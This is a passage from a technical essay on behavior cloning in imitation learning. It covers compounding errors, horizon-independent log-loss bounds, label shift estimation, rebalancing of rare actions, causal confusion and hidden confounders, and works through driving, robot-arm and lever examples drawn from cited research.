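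The ratio can also be finite but too large to give a useful bound. Suppose the expert in the driving example becomes more careful, so that after a correct action in slight drift the car moves to far drift with probability 0.0001 instead of 0.01, while the learner's error rates stay the same. The held-out error falls from 2.4% to 1.4%, but the on-policy error falls only from 18.1% to 16.3%, because the learner mostly reaches far drift through its own mistakes. C rises from 15 to about 1,330, which makes the bound useless. In practice the learner would probably do worse than calculated, since the more careful driver's recordings would contain even fewer examples of far drift.

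Spencer and colleagues speculate that the Goldilocks regime is relatively common in real applications, but their paper doesn't measure C on any real task. Bagnell describes a case that looks harder, in which a linear model learned to steer a car in a video game from recordings of a person playing. Its held-out error was close to its training error, so it was not overfitting, and he considers a linear model perfectly adequate for the task. The car still fell off the track three or four times per lap, and adding more recordings did not fix this. One would expect this if the added recordings, like the earlier ones, covered the middle of the track.

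### Why older benchmarks showed little harm

Spencer and colleagues found that cloning mostly did well on the standard benchmarks of the time, even though badly compounding errors should make it do poorly. They trained expert agents by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward), recorded 25 episodes from each, and cloned them. The table gives the average reward over seven random seeds and the spread they reported. Higher is better, so negative scores are better when they are closer to zero.

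| Task | Expert | Cloned policy |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 ± 11.5 | −78.4 ± 14.2 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 ± 10.9 | −107.8 ± 16.4 |
| Hopper | 3554 ± 216 | 3258 ± 396 |
| Walker2d | 5496 ± 89 | 5349 ± 634 |
| HalfCheetah | 4487 ± 164 | 4605 ± 143 |
| Ant | 4186 ± 1081 | 3353 ± 1801 |

The task in CartPole is to balance a pole on a cart, and the last four tasks involve simulated bodies that run or walk. The cloned policy did slightly better than its expert on HalfCheetah. The largest shortfall was on Ant, at about 20%, but the results there vary so widely that seven seeds are too few to tell how much of it is real.

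Their explanation is that these benchmarks belong to the easy regime. They also report that when they repeated experiments in which other researchers had found cloning to be weak, they got reasonable results with stronger optimization and different model classes. That fits their view that the earlier failures came from misspecified models. This is plausible when the expert is a neural network, since another network that sees the same inputs should be able to copy it. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a human driver who notices things the camera doesn't.

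The table reports reward, though, while the same paper recommends that future benchmarks measure on-policy error. A cloned walker might constantly disagree with its expert and still walk. Forgiving dynamics, with a small u, would produce similar scores to a realizable expert, so we can't distinguish the two from reward alone. The 2021 results therefore show that several popular tests were too easy to exhibit compounding error, but they aren't evidence that it is rare.

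### What log loss does for long episodes

The classical bound treats ε as given and doesn't cover how small ε gets after training on n recorded episodes. Under some conditions, longer episodes don't make a small ε harder to achieve.

The conditions concern how the learner is trained. Suppose it outputs a probability for each action. Its *log loss* at a decision is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave the expert's action. The loss is zero if that probability was one, and infinite if it was zero. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the log loss summed over an episode is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner would choose the expert's whole sequence of actions. A learner that minimizes log loss is therefore fitting entire episodes, even though it trains on one decision at a time.

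Now suppose that the expert is deterministic and that the learner chooses from N policies, one of which is the expert's. The n episodes are independent, and the learner picks the policy with the lowest total log loss. The expert's policy has a total loss of zero, so the chosen policy must too, which means that it takes the expert's action with probability 1 in every recorded state.

Consider a bad policy that would depart from the expert at least once in a fraction p of episodes. Its chance of getting through n recorded episodes with zero log loss is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). Adding up this chance over all N policies shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy satisfies

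p ≤ ln(N/δ)/n.

If R is the maximum cost of an episode, the expected extra cost is at most R × ln(N/δ)/n. The horizon does not appear in this bound.

For a million policies, 1,000 recorded episodes and δ = 5%, p is at most 1.7%. In a task that either succeeds or fails at the end, so that R = 1, cloning adds at most 1.7 percentage points to the failure rate, whether the episode has 100 decisions or 10,000. If instead every decision can incur a loss of 1, then R = T, and the bound grows linearly with T, from 1.7 at T = 100 to 17 at T = 1,000.

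This is consistent with the classical T²ε bound. In Janson's three-state problem, p equals Tε, so T²ε equals Tp. The classical bound looks quadratic because the error per decision stays fixed as episodes get longer. Here the chance of departing from the expert somewhere in an episode stays fixed, and the error per decision can then shrink in proportion to 1/T. Longer episodes bring more chances to go wrong, but each recording also contains more of the expert's decisions to learn from.

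This extra information helps only if the same rule applies throughout the episode. A learner with a separate rule for each of the T decisions, and M candidates for each rule, has N = M^T policies to choose from. Then ln N = T × ln M, and with R = T the growth is quadratic again. On the hardest problems of this kind, no method can avoid a shortfall in reward that grows as the number of states times T²/n, even if it can ask the expert what to do in the states it visits.

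When the expert is deterministic and belongs to the class, any deterministic policy that makes no mistakes on the recordings has the same guarantee, so log loss is not essential. Log loss matters more when the expert randomizes, as when a driver passes an obstacle on the left 60% of the time and on the right 40%. Counting mistakes would teach the learner always to go left, whereas log loss rewards it for matching the proportions. A similar bound holds here, but its main term shrinks only as 1/√n.

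The result depends most on realizability, the assumption that the expert is in the policy class. It belongs to what Spencer and colleagues call the easy regime, with n episodes in place of unlimited data. If the expert is not in the class, the class may contain no policy with zero log loss, the argument above fails, and collecting more episodes may leave p unchanged. Neural networks also form an infinite class, so applying the bound to them requires replacing N with some measure of their effective size.

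### Continuous actions

In all these arguments, a decision is either right or wrong. That suits a choice between braking and accelerating, but a steering angle is continuous. A learner that steers 3.01 degrees where the expert steered 3 counts as wrong, and it will be wrong in this way at practically every decision. Then ε is close to 1 and T²ε is useless. The log-loss argument also fails, because a deterministic policy that is off by a hundredth of a degree assigns zero probability to the expert's exact action.

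The natural measure of harm is now the size of the error, which can grow with each decision. If the car's deviation from the expert's path increases by 20% at every decision, a deviation of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 38 decisions. Errors can grow this way even when the system is stable and the expert makes it more stable, not only when the system is unstable to begin with, like a broom balanced on a hand.

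Here is a small invented example. The state consists of two numbers, y and z, the action is u (no longer the cost of a mistake), and w is a random gust:

next y = p × y + z + u

next z = −0.5 × y + w.

p is 1.2 in system A and −1.2 in system B. Both systems are stable. If nobody acts, the effect of a gust shrinks by about 29% per step on average. The expert uses u = −z − p × y, which brings y back to zero in a single step.

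Every recording starts with y = 0, and the expert keeps it there. The recordings therefore show only that the expert plays u = −z, and they look the same in both systems. The learner copies this almost perfectly, but it also needs some response to nonzero values of y, which it has never seen. If its policy is smooth, then for small deviations that response is roughly a constant k times y. With u = −z + k × y,

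next y = (p + k) × y + the learner's small error.

The deviation shrinks only if p + k lies between −1 and 1. This requires k between −2.2 and −0.2 in system A and between 0.2 and 2.2 in system B, so no value of k works in both. Whatever k the learner picks, its deviation grows by at least 20% per decision in one or both systems. The learner could have stayed safe by doing nothing, but then it would not be imitating the expert.

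This is covariate shift in its most severe form, because two experts with opposite responses leave identical recordings.

The conclusion extends well beyond this example. Suppose the dynamics are exponentially stable, meaning that disturbances die away at least as fast as some fixed geometric rate, and the expert is smooth and deterministic. For any algorithm that learns only from the expert's recordings and produces a smooth, deterministic policy based on the current state, there are problems on which the policy's error in use exceeds its error on the expert's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. Changing the loss does not remove this limitation, because it comes from the recordings.

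The result does not cover policies with memory, which could compare successive values of y, work out which system they were in and respond accordingly. It also does not cover policies with abrupt jumps, policies whose randomness varies strongly from state to state, or policies that commit to several actions at a time. The result may also not hold if the recordings are more varied. If the expert's y had wobbled a little, the recordings would have shown how the expert corrects it, much as the less careful driver's recordings included more examples of far drift.

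The result concerns the worst problems in a class, so it does not imply that a typical robot's deviations will grow exponentially. A real deviation also stops growing when it meets a physical limit, such as a barrier or the end of a joint's range. But the result does show that a stable system and a good expert are not enough to rule out exponential growth.

### How the controller changes the damage

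Many robot policies don't move the motors directly. The policy outputs a target position, and a simple controller pulls the joint towards it like a spring with a shock absorber. Two settings, called gains, govern this: the stiffness of the spring, α, and the strength of the damping, β. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, analyses how they affect a cloned policy. ("PD" stands for proportional-derivative, the usual name for this type of controller.)

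An error in the policy's target reaches the joint through the spring, so a stiffer spring passes on more of it. The spring also pulls the joint back towards the expert's path, and the damping absorbs the motion. For a single joint with random target errors of intensity σ², Seo gives the long-run variance of the joint's deviation from the expert's path as

σ²α/(2β).

Halving the stiffness and doubling the damping cuts this variance to a quarter. The target errors may get larger, because a soft, heavily damped joint makes the expert's targets harder to predict. If σ² doubled, the variance would still fall by half, although the policy would look worse on held-out data.

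Held-out loss can therefore rank two controllers in the wrong order. Seo cites experiments by Bronars and colleagues in which policies with low stiffness and high damping succeeded more often on the task despite a higher held-out loss.

Seo also bounds the probability that the joint ever strays further than a distance r from the expert's path. For one joint the bound is

2(T + 1) × exp(−r²/(2ΓL)),

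where L is the held-out loss plus an allowance for limited data, and Γ measures how strongly the controller amplifies target errors. If r² is 20 times ΓL, the bound is 0.9% for T = 100 and 9% for T = 1,000, provided that Γ has levelled off by then. Doubling ΓL at T = 100 pushes it above 100%. Amplification matters far more here than the length of the episode, which is almost the reverse of the classical bound.

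The difference comes from the assumptions. Seo assumes that the learner's errors average zero and are independent from one decision to the next, that the loss is squared error, and that the dynamics are approximately linear and stable. Independent errors partly cancel, and the effects of old errors fade under a stable controller. In the two-system example, by contrast, the learner's error depends on how far it has already strayed, so each deviation leads to another in a consistent pattern. Seo acknowledges that accumulated covariate shift can make errors dependent, and suggests enlarging the error term to allow for it.

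That repair may have to be large. The bound also assumes that the loss when the robot acts is no greater than the loss on held-out recordings plus the allowance for limited data. An ordinary statistical argument supports this only when both losses are measured on the same distribution of states, and a cloned policy changes that distribution. The analysis is most convincing for small, rapidly varying errors close to the expert's path, which the controller can damp before the robot reaches unfamiliar states.

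## When is label shift the right description?

Label shift fails in the driving example because far drift becomes much more common than slight drift, although both require the same action. In that example, the expert acts in response to the state. Label shift is a better description when something the expert has in mind produces both the state and the action.

### When an intention comes first

Suppose a model uses a car's position in its lane to predict which way the driver will turn at a fork in the road. In the recordings, half of the drivers turn left. Of these, 80% have already moved to the left side of the lane, compared with 20% of the drivers who turn right. A car on the left side therefore turns left 80% of the time.

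Then a shopping centre opens on the right-hand road, and only 20% of drivers turn left. Drivers making each turn position their cars as before, so P(position|turn) stays the same and label shift holds exactly. But a car on the left side now turns left only half the time, because left-turners and right-turners on that side each make up 16% of all drivers (0.2 × 0.8 and 0.8 × 0.2). A model trained on the old recordings would still predict an 80% chance of a left turn, while Bayes' rule with the new turn frequencies gives the correct 50%.

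Label shift can hold even when an unobserved variable affects both the input and the label. The driver's intention is such a variable, but label shift holds because the intention can be fully inferred from the turn. Lipton and colleagues warn that neither label shift nor covariate shift holds when there is such a variable, which is good general advice but a little too strong.

The example depends on people driving. Once a cloned policy drives, the car's position results from the policy's own earlier steering and no longer indicates where anyone wants to go. A policy that had drifted left by mistake would then be more likely to turn left. So label shift can describe the difference between two groups of human drivers and still misdescribe the shift that the learner causes.

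### A changed mix of tasks

A robot's mix of tasks may also differ from the mix in its demonstrations. Suppose it learned from equal numbers of cup and plate episodes, and 90% of its work now involves cups. Every episode contains one command to close the gripper. Cups were in half of the scenes where the robot received that command and are now in 90% of them, so P(state|action) has changed. Label shift would hold if each command were used in only one task, but robots close their grippers and lower their arms in almost every task.

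The label shift assumption is more plausible when the label is the task itself. Suppose a program guesses from the objects on a table whether someone is cooking or washing up. The task causes those objects to be there, and a change in how often people cook need not change what cooking looks like.

Usually, though, the robot's input includes an instruction. The expert's action for a given scene and instruction doesn't depend on how often people give that instruction, so a new mix of instructions is covariate shift. In *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning*, Hawke, Shen and colleagues (2019) point out that a camera image at an intersection doesn't show which way the car should go, so they also give their policy a route command. Without that command, a new mix of routes would change the expert's actions for the same image. This could still be label shift, but only if each action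 kept occurring in the same mix of scenes. If the car made more left turns at junctions but met no more left-hand bends, junctions would make up a larger share of the scenes where it steers left, and the shift would not be label shift.

### Estimating the new label frequencies

When label shift does hold, an analyst can correct for it without any labels from the new setting. The method of Lipton and colleagues has five steps:

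1. Train a classifier on half of the labeled data.
2. On the other half, count how often it predicts each label when each label is correct. These counts form the *confusion matrix*.
3. Run the classifier on unlabeled inputs from the new setting and count its predictions.
4. Solve for the label frequencies that would produce those predictions.
5. Retrain with each example weighted by w(y) = Q(y)/P(y), the ratio of its label's new frequency to its old one.

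The fourth step relies on the assumption. If the inputs behind each label are the same as before, the classifier must make the same mistakes on them at the same rates. This gives one linear equation per label:

share of predictions equal to i = sum over y of Pr(predict i | label y) × Q(y).

The classifier can be inaccurate or biased, as long as the matrix is invertible. The matrix isn't invertible if, for example, the classifier can't distinguish two of the labels at all. Sampling noise can produce negative weights, which the method sets to zero.

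In the driving example, the learner itself can serve as the classifier. On the expert's recordings, it steers in 1% of the states where going straight is right. Where steering back is right, four-fifths of the states are slight drift and one-fifth are far drift, so it steers in 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86% of them. When the learner drives, it steers in 28.4% of its decisions. If q is the share of states in which steering is right, then

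0.86 × q + 0.01 × (1 − q) = 0.284,

which gives q = 32%. The true figure is 45%. The estimate is too low because the learner, on its own states, steers in only 61% of the cases that require it. The equation still assumes 86%.

The same assumption also predicts the on-policy error rate. On the recordings, the learner is wrong in 1% of "go straight" cases and 14% of "steer back" cases, so the predicted rate is 0.68 × 1% + 0.32 × 14% = 5.2%. The actual rate is 18.1%. As the table shows, better estimates of the action frequencies would hardly improve this prediction.

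| | Recordings | Reweighted with estimated frequencies | Reweighted with true frequencies | Learner's own states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 88.9% | 67.8% | 54.6% | 54.6% |
| Slight drift | 8.9% | 25.8% | 36.3% | 11.4% |
| Far drift | 2.2% | 6.4% | 9.1% | 34.0% |
| Error rate | 2.4% | 5.2% | 6.9% | 18.1% |

Even with the true frequencies, the forecast is only 6.9%. This is because reweighting by action keeps slight drift four times as common as far drift, but far drift is actually more common.

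Detecting the mismatch doesn't require asking the expert anything. Lipton and colleagues suggest checking the label shift assumption by comparing the reweighted training inputs with the inputs met in use. Here, far drift makes up 6.4% of the reweighted recordings and 34% of the learner's log, a gap far too large to be noise.

### The likelihood-based alternative

The older approach of Saerens and colleagues uses the model's probabilities instead of a confusion matrix. As Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) describe it in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, the procedure starts with the training label frequencies as a guess for the new data. It uses Bayes' rule to adjust the model's probabilities for every new input, averages the adjusted probabilities to get a better guess, and repeats these steps until the guess stops changing.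 They prove that the likelihood has no local maxima below the global maximum where the procedure could get stuck.

The model's probabilities must be *calibrated*, meaning that labels given a probability of 70% are correct 70% of the time. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated, so Alexandari and colleagues first recalibrate the model on held-out data. With that step, their method generally did better than the confusion-matrix methods on image datasets, and it needs no retraining. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that the method's squared error could be 2 to 10 times lower. The paper attributes this to information lost in the confusion matrix, which counts a barely preferred label the same as a nearly certain one.

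Suppose the learner in the driving example samples its actions from its own probabilities, with a 1% chance of steering in the centre, 95% in slight drift and 50% in far drift. The likelihood procedure then estimates the share of steering at about 45%, which is almost exactly right. This is partly luck, because the probabilities aren't calibrated, and the procedure counts too much steering in the centre and too little in far drift. The forecast error is still only about 7%.

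### Correcting the policy can still help

A correction based on the wrong assumption may still improve the policy. The confusion-matrix estimate of 32% gives "steer back" a weight of 2.9 and "go straight" a weight of 0.76, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of steering by 3.8. The learner's probability of steering rises from 1% to 3.7% in the centre, from 95% to 98.6% in slight drift and from 50% to 79% in far drift.

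When the corrected learner drives, its on-policy error falls from 18.1% to 6.4%. Its held-out error rises from 2.4% to 3.9% because it now steers more often in the centre, where it shouldn't steer. Those extra mistakes also push the car out of the centre more often. The car still spends 45% of its time off-centre, about the same as before, but less of that time in far drift.

Label shift doesn't explain the improvement. The correction works in far drift because the learner was undecided there, and the correction pushed it towards the rarer action, which happens to be right. If the learner had given steering a probability of only 5%, the same correction would have raised it to just 17%. If it had been certain of the right action everywhere, the correction would have changed nothing.

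### Rare actions are not a shift

The most important actions are often rare in demonstrations. A careful driver seldom brakes hard, and most frames show a car going straight. This is called *class imbalance*. Label shift is a difference between two datasets, so imbalance within one does not imply it. If hard braking is the right action in 1% of the recorded states and 1% of the states met in use, there is class imbalance but no label shift.

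Balancing the labels in that case creates a shift that wasn't there. Suppose an unclear shape at the roadside calls for braking 10% of the time. Raising braking from 1% to 50% of the training weight multiplies the odds of braking by 99, so a model that fits the reweighted data would brake for 92% of such shapes. This may still be a good policy if a missed stop is much worse than a needless one, and a factor of 99 is correct if it is 99 times as bad. But that reasoning depends on how bad each mistake is and would be just as valid if nothing had shifted.

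Drivers brake more often in heavier traffic, but this is label shift only if every reason for braking, including queues, red lights and children running into the road, grows by the same factor. A cloned policy that brakes late also changes P(state|brake), because when it should be braking, the car is moving faster and is closer to the obstacle than in the recordings.

A policy can learn an action that is rare in its training data. In *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning*, Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki (2020) trained a policy on human play of Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools. Making a wooden pickaxe accounted for about 0.01% of the recorded choices for its type of action, and they expected the policy to neglect it. But when the player had the materials, the policy consistently gave this action a probability above 50%. Making a pickaxe is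 rare over a whole game because the situation that calls for it is rare, and the policy had learned to recognize that situation.

The policy did have trouble with other rare actions. It could make a crafting table but seldom placed it, even when it needed the table to make anything else. When the researchers hard-coded the crafting actions, the scores of three trained agents rose by 30%, 37% and 92%. They had also tried giving rare actions more weight and discarding samples that contained only common ones, but neither improved the results.

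### What happens when researchers rebalance demonstrations

Developers of driving policies often rebalance their training data by steering angle. *End-to-end driving simulation via angle branched network* (2018) divides the angles into 199 bins and keeps at most 2,000 samples from each. *OpenBot* (2020), which describes a small robot controlled by a smartphone, refers to the excess of straight driving as label imbalance and gives sharper turns more weight in the loss.

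Hawke and colleagues sample evenly across steering values, and then across speeds, so that each bin's total weight depends on its width rather than its number of frames. Suppose 90,000 frames have steering angles between 0 and 2 degrees and 10,000 have angles between 2 and 20. The second bin is nine times as wide, so it gets 90% of the weight, and each turning frame counts 81 times as much as a straight one. They trained their policy on about 30 hours of driving and tested it over 35 kilometres of city streets. The models they compare differ in cameras, pre-training and amount of data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balancing.

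An action with several parts is harder to balance. *Multi-modal Sensor Fusion-Based Deep Neural Network for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2020) starts with data in which nearly 90% of steering angles are within 5 degrees of straight, discards 80% of those frames and adds six copies of the rest. This evens out the steering angles but greatly increases the share of high-speed frames. The paper warns that the car may then fail to learn to stop.

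The practice is also used outside driving. In the game recordings behind *Player-1* (2026), left mouse clicks make up less than 1% of inputs but are often critical. Training draws from overlapping pools, such as "keyboard", "click" and "movement and click", and the pool weights imply that clicks make up at least 44% of the draws. *Player-1* justifies this by the importance of these actions for progress in the game, which doesn't require clicks to be more common in deployment than in the recordings.

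Toromanoff, Wirbel and colleagues (2018), in *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera*, treat rare turns and rare mistakes as separate problems. For the turns, they tried three rebalanced datasets, two that dropped about 50% and 85% of the straight frames and one that oversampled sharp turns. To teach the car to recover from mistakes, they generated images showing the view from a car displaced from its path and calculated new steering labels for them, much as Pomerleau had done. They consider this step the key to making imitation learning viable.

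Changing the mix of training tasks allows a cleaner test. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Majority*, trained a simulated robot arm on ten tasks with very unequal numbers of demonstrations, from 46 for the most common to 5 for the rarest, and tested it equally on all ten. They then sampled the rare tasks more often, to three degrees. Average success was 25.1%, 25.1% and 27.1%, compared with 26.5% without resampling. If the unequal mix had been the main problem, correcting it should have raised success more.

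A shortage of demonstrations explains the results better. A fuller dataset, with 38 to 47 demonstrations per task, gave an average success rate of about 52%. Success on even the most common task fell from 79% to 57% with the unequal data, although it had the same 46 demonstrations and made up a larger share of the total, presumably because there were fewer demonstrations of similar tasks. On the rare tasks, the arm became four times as likely to fail while approaching the object, but only 1.6 times as likely to fail afterwards. Zhu and colleagues conclude that too few examples had weakened its spatial reasoning, though failures after the approach were already common, so they had less room to increase. Their remedy creates new approach movements for the rare tasks, which adds situations that resampling can't supply. Rare tasks remain difficult. *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for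 Long-Tailed Robotic Policies* (2026) describes another method, which raised success on three of them from 11.3% to 23.5% with one robot model, but only from 19.0% to 21.6% with another.

Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, report more success with reweighting. In one simulated experiment, a light bulb signals whether the robot arm should open a drawer or move a slider. The arm was significantly worse at the slider when trained on 10 slider and 20 drawer demonstrations than when trained on 15 of each. Re-Mix, an existing method that gives more weight to behaviors on which the policy does worse than a reference policy, made the arm better at the slider than training on the balanced data did, but worse at the drawer.

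It is less clear whether repeating the rarer demonstrations helped. According to the paper's text, success was similar to that from training on balanced data in all but one case, a block that was hard to reach. But the chart's caption gives the unbalanced data as the comparison, in which case repetition gained almost nothing. Re-Mix also backfired when a third of the demonstrations were poor, because it gave the poor ones more weight.

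Covariate shift can explain the gain on the slider without label shift. Parekh and colleagues group their data by situation, not by action, and the policy observes the bulb that selects the task. A different mix of bulb states is therefore covariate shift, like a new mix of instructions.

Weights can also depend on when the expert's action changes. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) gives more weight to these moments, such as the start of braking. In a driving simulator, this reduced the error on the policy's own drives from 0.11 to 0.07 when the policy received the car's speed, and from 0.40 to 0.16 when it didn't. Weights based on the action alone couldn't single out changes in action, because they would give the first moment of braking the same weight as every later moment of a long stop.

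## What if the right action for the same observation changes?

In the driving example so far, the learner could tell the three states apart. A real policy receives an observation, such as a camera image, and different states can produce the same observation. The right action for a given image can then change even though the expert's rule stays fixed.

### A camera that confuses two states

Suppose the camera image looks the same whether the car is in the centre or in far drift, perhaps because the edge of the road resembles a lane marking. The expert sees the road directly and can tell the difference. The centre is 40 times as common as far drift in the recordings, so "go straight" is the right label for this image 40 times in 41.

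A learner that minimizes its mistakes will go straight whenever the car looks centred. Suppose it also steers back every time in slight drift. It disagrees with the expert only in far drift, and its held-out error is 2.2%, slightly lower than the original learner's 2.4%. On the road, one in 11 visits to slight drift ends in far drift, and the car gets there after about 1,200 decisions on average. The learner goes straight there, the barrier keeps the car where it is, and every later decision is wrong.

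If the input is the state, this is still covariate shift, because the expert's label for far drift is always "steer back". It is concept shift if the input is the image, because the probability that steering back is right for a centred-looking image rises from 1 in 41 to almost 1. The car looks centred in 91% of the recordings and eventually in all of the learner's images, so the density ratio never exceeds 1.1, and an engineer who compared the two sets of images would see little sign of a problem.

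Copying the expert's proportions doesn't solve the problem. A learner that randomly steers back for one in 41 centred-looking images can escape from far drift, but rarely does. In the long run it spends 72% of its time in far drift, and its on-policy error is 71%.

Giving the learner a memory of the previous image and action cuts its held-out error by a factor of 25, to 0.09%, but on the road it drives exactly as before. If the car already looked centred a moment ago and the expert was steering, the car must have been in far drift. The learner therefore fails on the recordings only when the car has just moved from slight drift to far drift. On the road, it goes straight when the car enters far drift, because a car that starts to look centred again has usually returned to the centre. At the next decision, its previous action is "go straight". In the recordings, the expert went straight only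 when the car was in the centre, so the learner goes straight again and stays stuck.

### Causal confusion

This failure resembles the braking loop, in which a policy copies its own previous action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) suggests that such loops can arise when the learner mistakes an effect of the expert's action for its cause. In its main example, a camera records both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy may learn to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings well but fails on the road. A policy that can't see the dashboard has to look for pedestrians instead, and it drives properly.

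To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs in five tasks. They added it as an extra number in MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and as a symbol on the screen in three Atari games. The comparison policies used the same demonstrations and network design, but their inputs had random noise in place of the extra number, or the unaltered screen in the Atari games. All the policies had almost no error on held-out data. Those with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the comparison policies or failed completely. In the Atari game Pong, the extra information lowered both the held-out loss and the reward.

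The same pattern appears in driving results by Wang and colleagues, which de Haan and colleagues reproduce. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted held-out actions better than one that didn't, but drove about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions.

Their remedy is to find out by experiment which inputs the policy should use. They train a single network while hiding random subsets of its n inputs, so that it contains a policy for each of the 2ⁿ possible subsets. They then let the network drive with different subsets and use linear regression to estimate how much each input raises or lowers an episode's total reward. Alternatively, an expert labels the states where these policies disagree most.

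In MountainCar and Hopper, the reward-based version found the right inputs within tens of episodes. The version with expert labels also found them, with far fewer labels than DAgger, which needed hundreds to reach a similar reward in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. On the Atari games, only the reward-based version worked.

The method also depends on causes and clues being in separate inputs. When the researchers mixed the three MountainCar inputs together, hiding one input no longer hid only the previous action, and the reward fell from −137 to −145 in the reward-based version and from −140 to −165 in the version with expert labels.

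A standard test for finding the misleading input from the recordings alone checks whether each input helps to predict the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. In MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues found that the inputs barely helped. The two genuine causes contributed 0.013 and 0.019 bits, and the misleading input contributed 0.027 bits. The test fails because the car's position and speed follow from the previous state and action, so they add almost no information even though the expert relies on them.

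### Is there a confounder?

De Haan and colleagues call the previous state and action confounders because they influence both the current state and the expert's next action. Spencer and colleagues object that the recordings include the previous state and action. If the learner observes everything that matters and has unlimited recordings covering every situation, cloning recovers the expert's action for each complete input. Spencer and colleagues therefore attribute the failures to limited data or a misspecified model.

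The brake light example supports their classification. The full image shows both the light and the pedestrian, and the expert's action for that image is the same no matter who has been driving, so this is covariate shift. Some of de Haan's policies also caught up when trained on many more demonstrations, as one would expect if the problem was limited data.

But the two accounts are easier to reconcile than the exchange suggests. De Haan and colleagues explain how a learner comes to make mistakes on certain inputs, and Spencer and colleagues explain why those inputs become common when the learner acts. De Haan and colleagues also describe causal confusion as an effect of distributional shift. The dispute is mainly about whether the word "confounder" fits, and the reply seems right about that.

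It is less convincing about the practical problem, because behavior cloning usually lacks recordings that cover every situation. Without them, a learner needs some way to choose among policies that fit the available recordings equally well. Spencer and colleagues also say that the intervention method requires an expert, but only the version with expert labels does.

They do accept that unobserved confounders would cause poor performance even with unlimited data, but they say this would show up as covariate shift. In the camera example, that is correct for the states, but the learner sees only the images, and for the images it is concept shift.

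### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

When an expert can see a state that is hidden from the learner, the expert's past actions give information about that state. The learner's own past actions carry no such information. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) uses "delusion" to mean the mistake of treating them as if they did. Its solution is to treat each of the learner's actions as an *intervention*, which the learner imposes on the world and can learn from only through its effects. The paper adds that the mistake can't arise without a hidden confounder and may matter little in many practical domains.

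*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies a simple example from that earlier work. One of five levers is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which one and pulls it 80% of the time, and otherwise pulls one of the other four at random. Each pull produces a signal, a plus or a minus, that is misleading 30% of the time. The learner sees the history of pulls and signals but doesn't know the correct lever.

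Suppose the learner pulls lever 3 at random and gets a minus. The chance of a minus is 30% if lever 3 is correct and 70% if another lever is, so the learner should multiply the odds on lever 3 by 0.3/0.7 = 0.43, which lowers its probability of being correct from 20% to 10%. But a cloned policy has learned from histories in which the expert chose the lever. An expert pulls lever 3 with probability 80% if it is correct and 5% if it isn't, so the cloned policy also multiplies the odds by 16. This raises the probability to 63%, and the policy will probably pull lever 3 again. Each further pull multiplies the odds by 16 again, which more than offsets the effect of a minus.

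The policy therefore settles on an arbitrary lever, which is the right one in one episode out of five. In the simulation by Swamy and colleagues, its accuracy was still one in five after 2,000 pulls, while a learner that did not count its own pulls as evidence matched the expert.

They also found that, at certain thresholds, a small change in the reliability of the expert or the signals turned success into complete failure. A less reliable expert made cloning safer. If the expert were wrong 70% of the time, a pull would multiply the odds by only 1.7, and a single minus would outweigh it. Swamy and colleagues relate this to the density ratio, since an expert who makes more mistakes produces histories more like the learner's.

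They describe the effect of the missing context as covariate shift. However, the right action for the history the learner sees has changed, which is concept shift caused by the policy's own behavior. After "lever 3, minus", the expert pulls lever 3 again 52% of the time in the recordings, but would do so only 12% of the time if the learner had made the first pull.

The same correction frees the car in the driving example. When the car goes from slight drift to looking centred, the odds are 10 to 1 that it is in the centre. A learner that treats going straight as the expert's choice rules out far drift after one decision, because the expert never goes straight there. If it treats going straight as an intervention, it learns only from what happens next. A car in the centre drifts slightly 1% of the time, while a car against the barrier stays there. After about 230 decisions without another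 slight drift, far drift is more likely, and the learner should steer back. If the car was in the centre, the next image will show slight drift. This reasoning requires knowledge of how the car moves, which a policy that only predicts the expert's actions may not have.

### A compass in the wind

In the camera and lever examples, the learner's own behavior changes what an observation means, but an outside change can do the same. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) isolates this effect in an example with only one decision per episode, so mistakes can't compound.

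A traveler chooses between two routes to a goal. The exposed route succeeds in calm weather and fails in wind, while the sheltered route succeeds three times in four in any weather. The wind blows in a quarter of the recorded episodes, but nobody observes it. Both routes therefore succeed equally often, and the expert takes whichever one it is facing, which is the sheltered route two-thirds of the time. The learner can't observe which route it is facing, but it has a compass that indicates that route in calm weather and the other one in wind.

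In the recordings, the expert takes the exposed route with probability 3/5 when the compass indicates that route, and the sheltered route with probability 6/7 when the compass indicates that one. A learner that minimizes disagreements therefore follows the compass. In calm weather its success rate is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 3/4 = 5/6. In wind the compass sends it down the exposed route two-thirds of the time, where it always fails, so it succeeds only 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 of the time. Now suppose the wind blows in three-quarters of episodes instead of one-quarter:

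old wind: 3/4 × 5/6 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.688

new wind: 1/4 × 5/6 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 0.396.

| Policy | Agreement with expert, old → new wind | Success, old → new wind |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100% → 100% | 0.750 → 0.583 |
| Follow the compass | 75% → 25% | 0.688 → 0.396 |
| Ignore the compass, always take the sheltered route | 67% → 67% | 0.750 → 0.750 |
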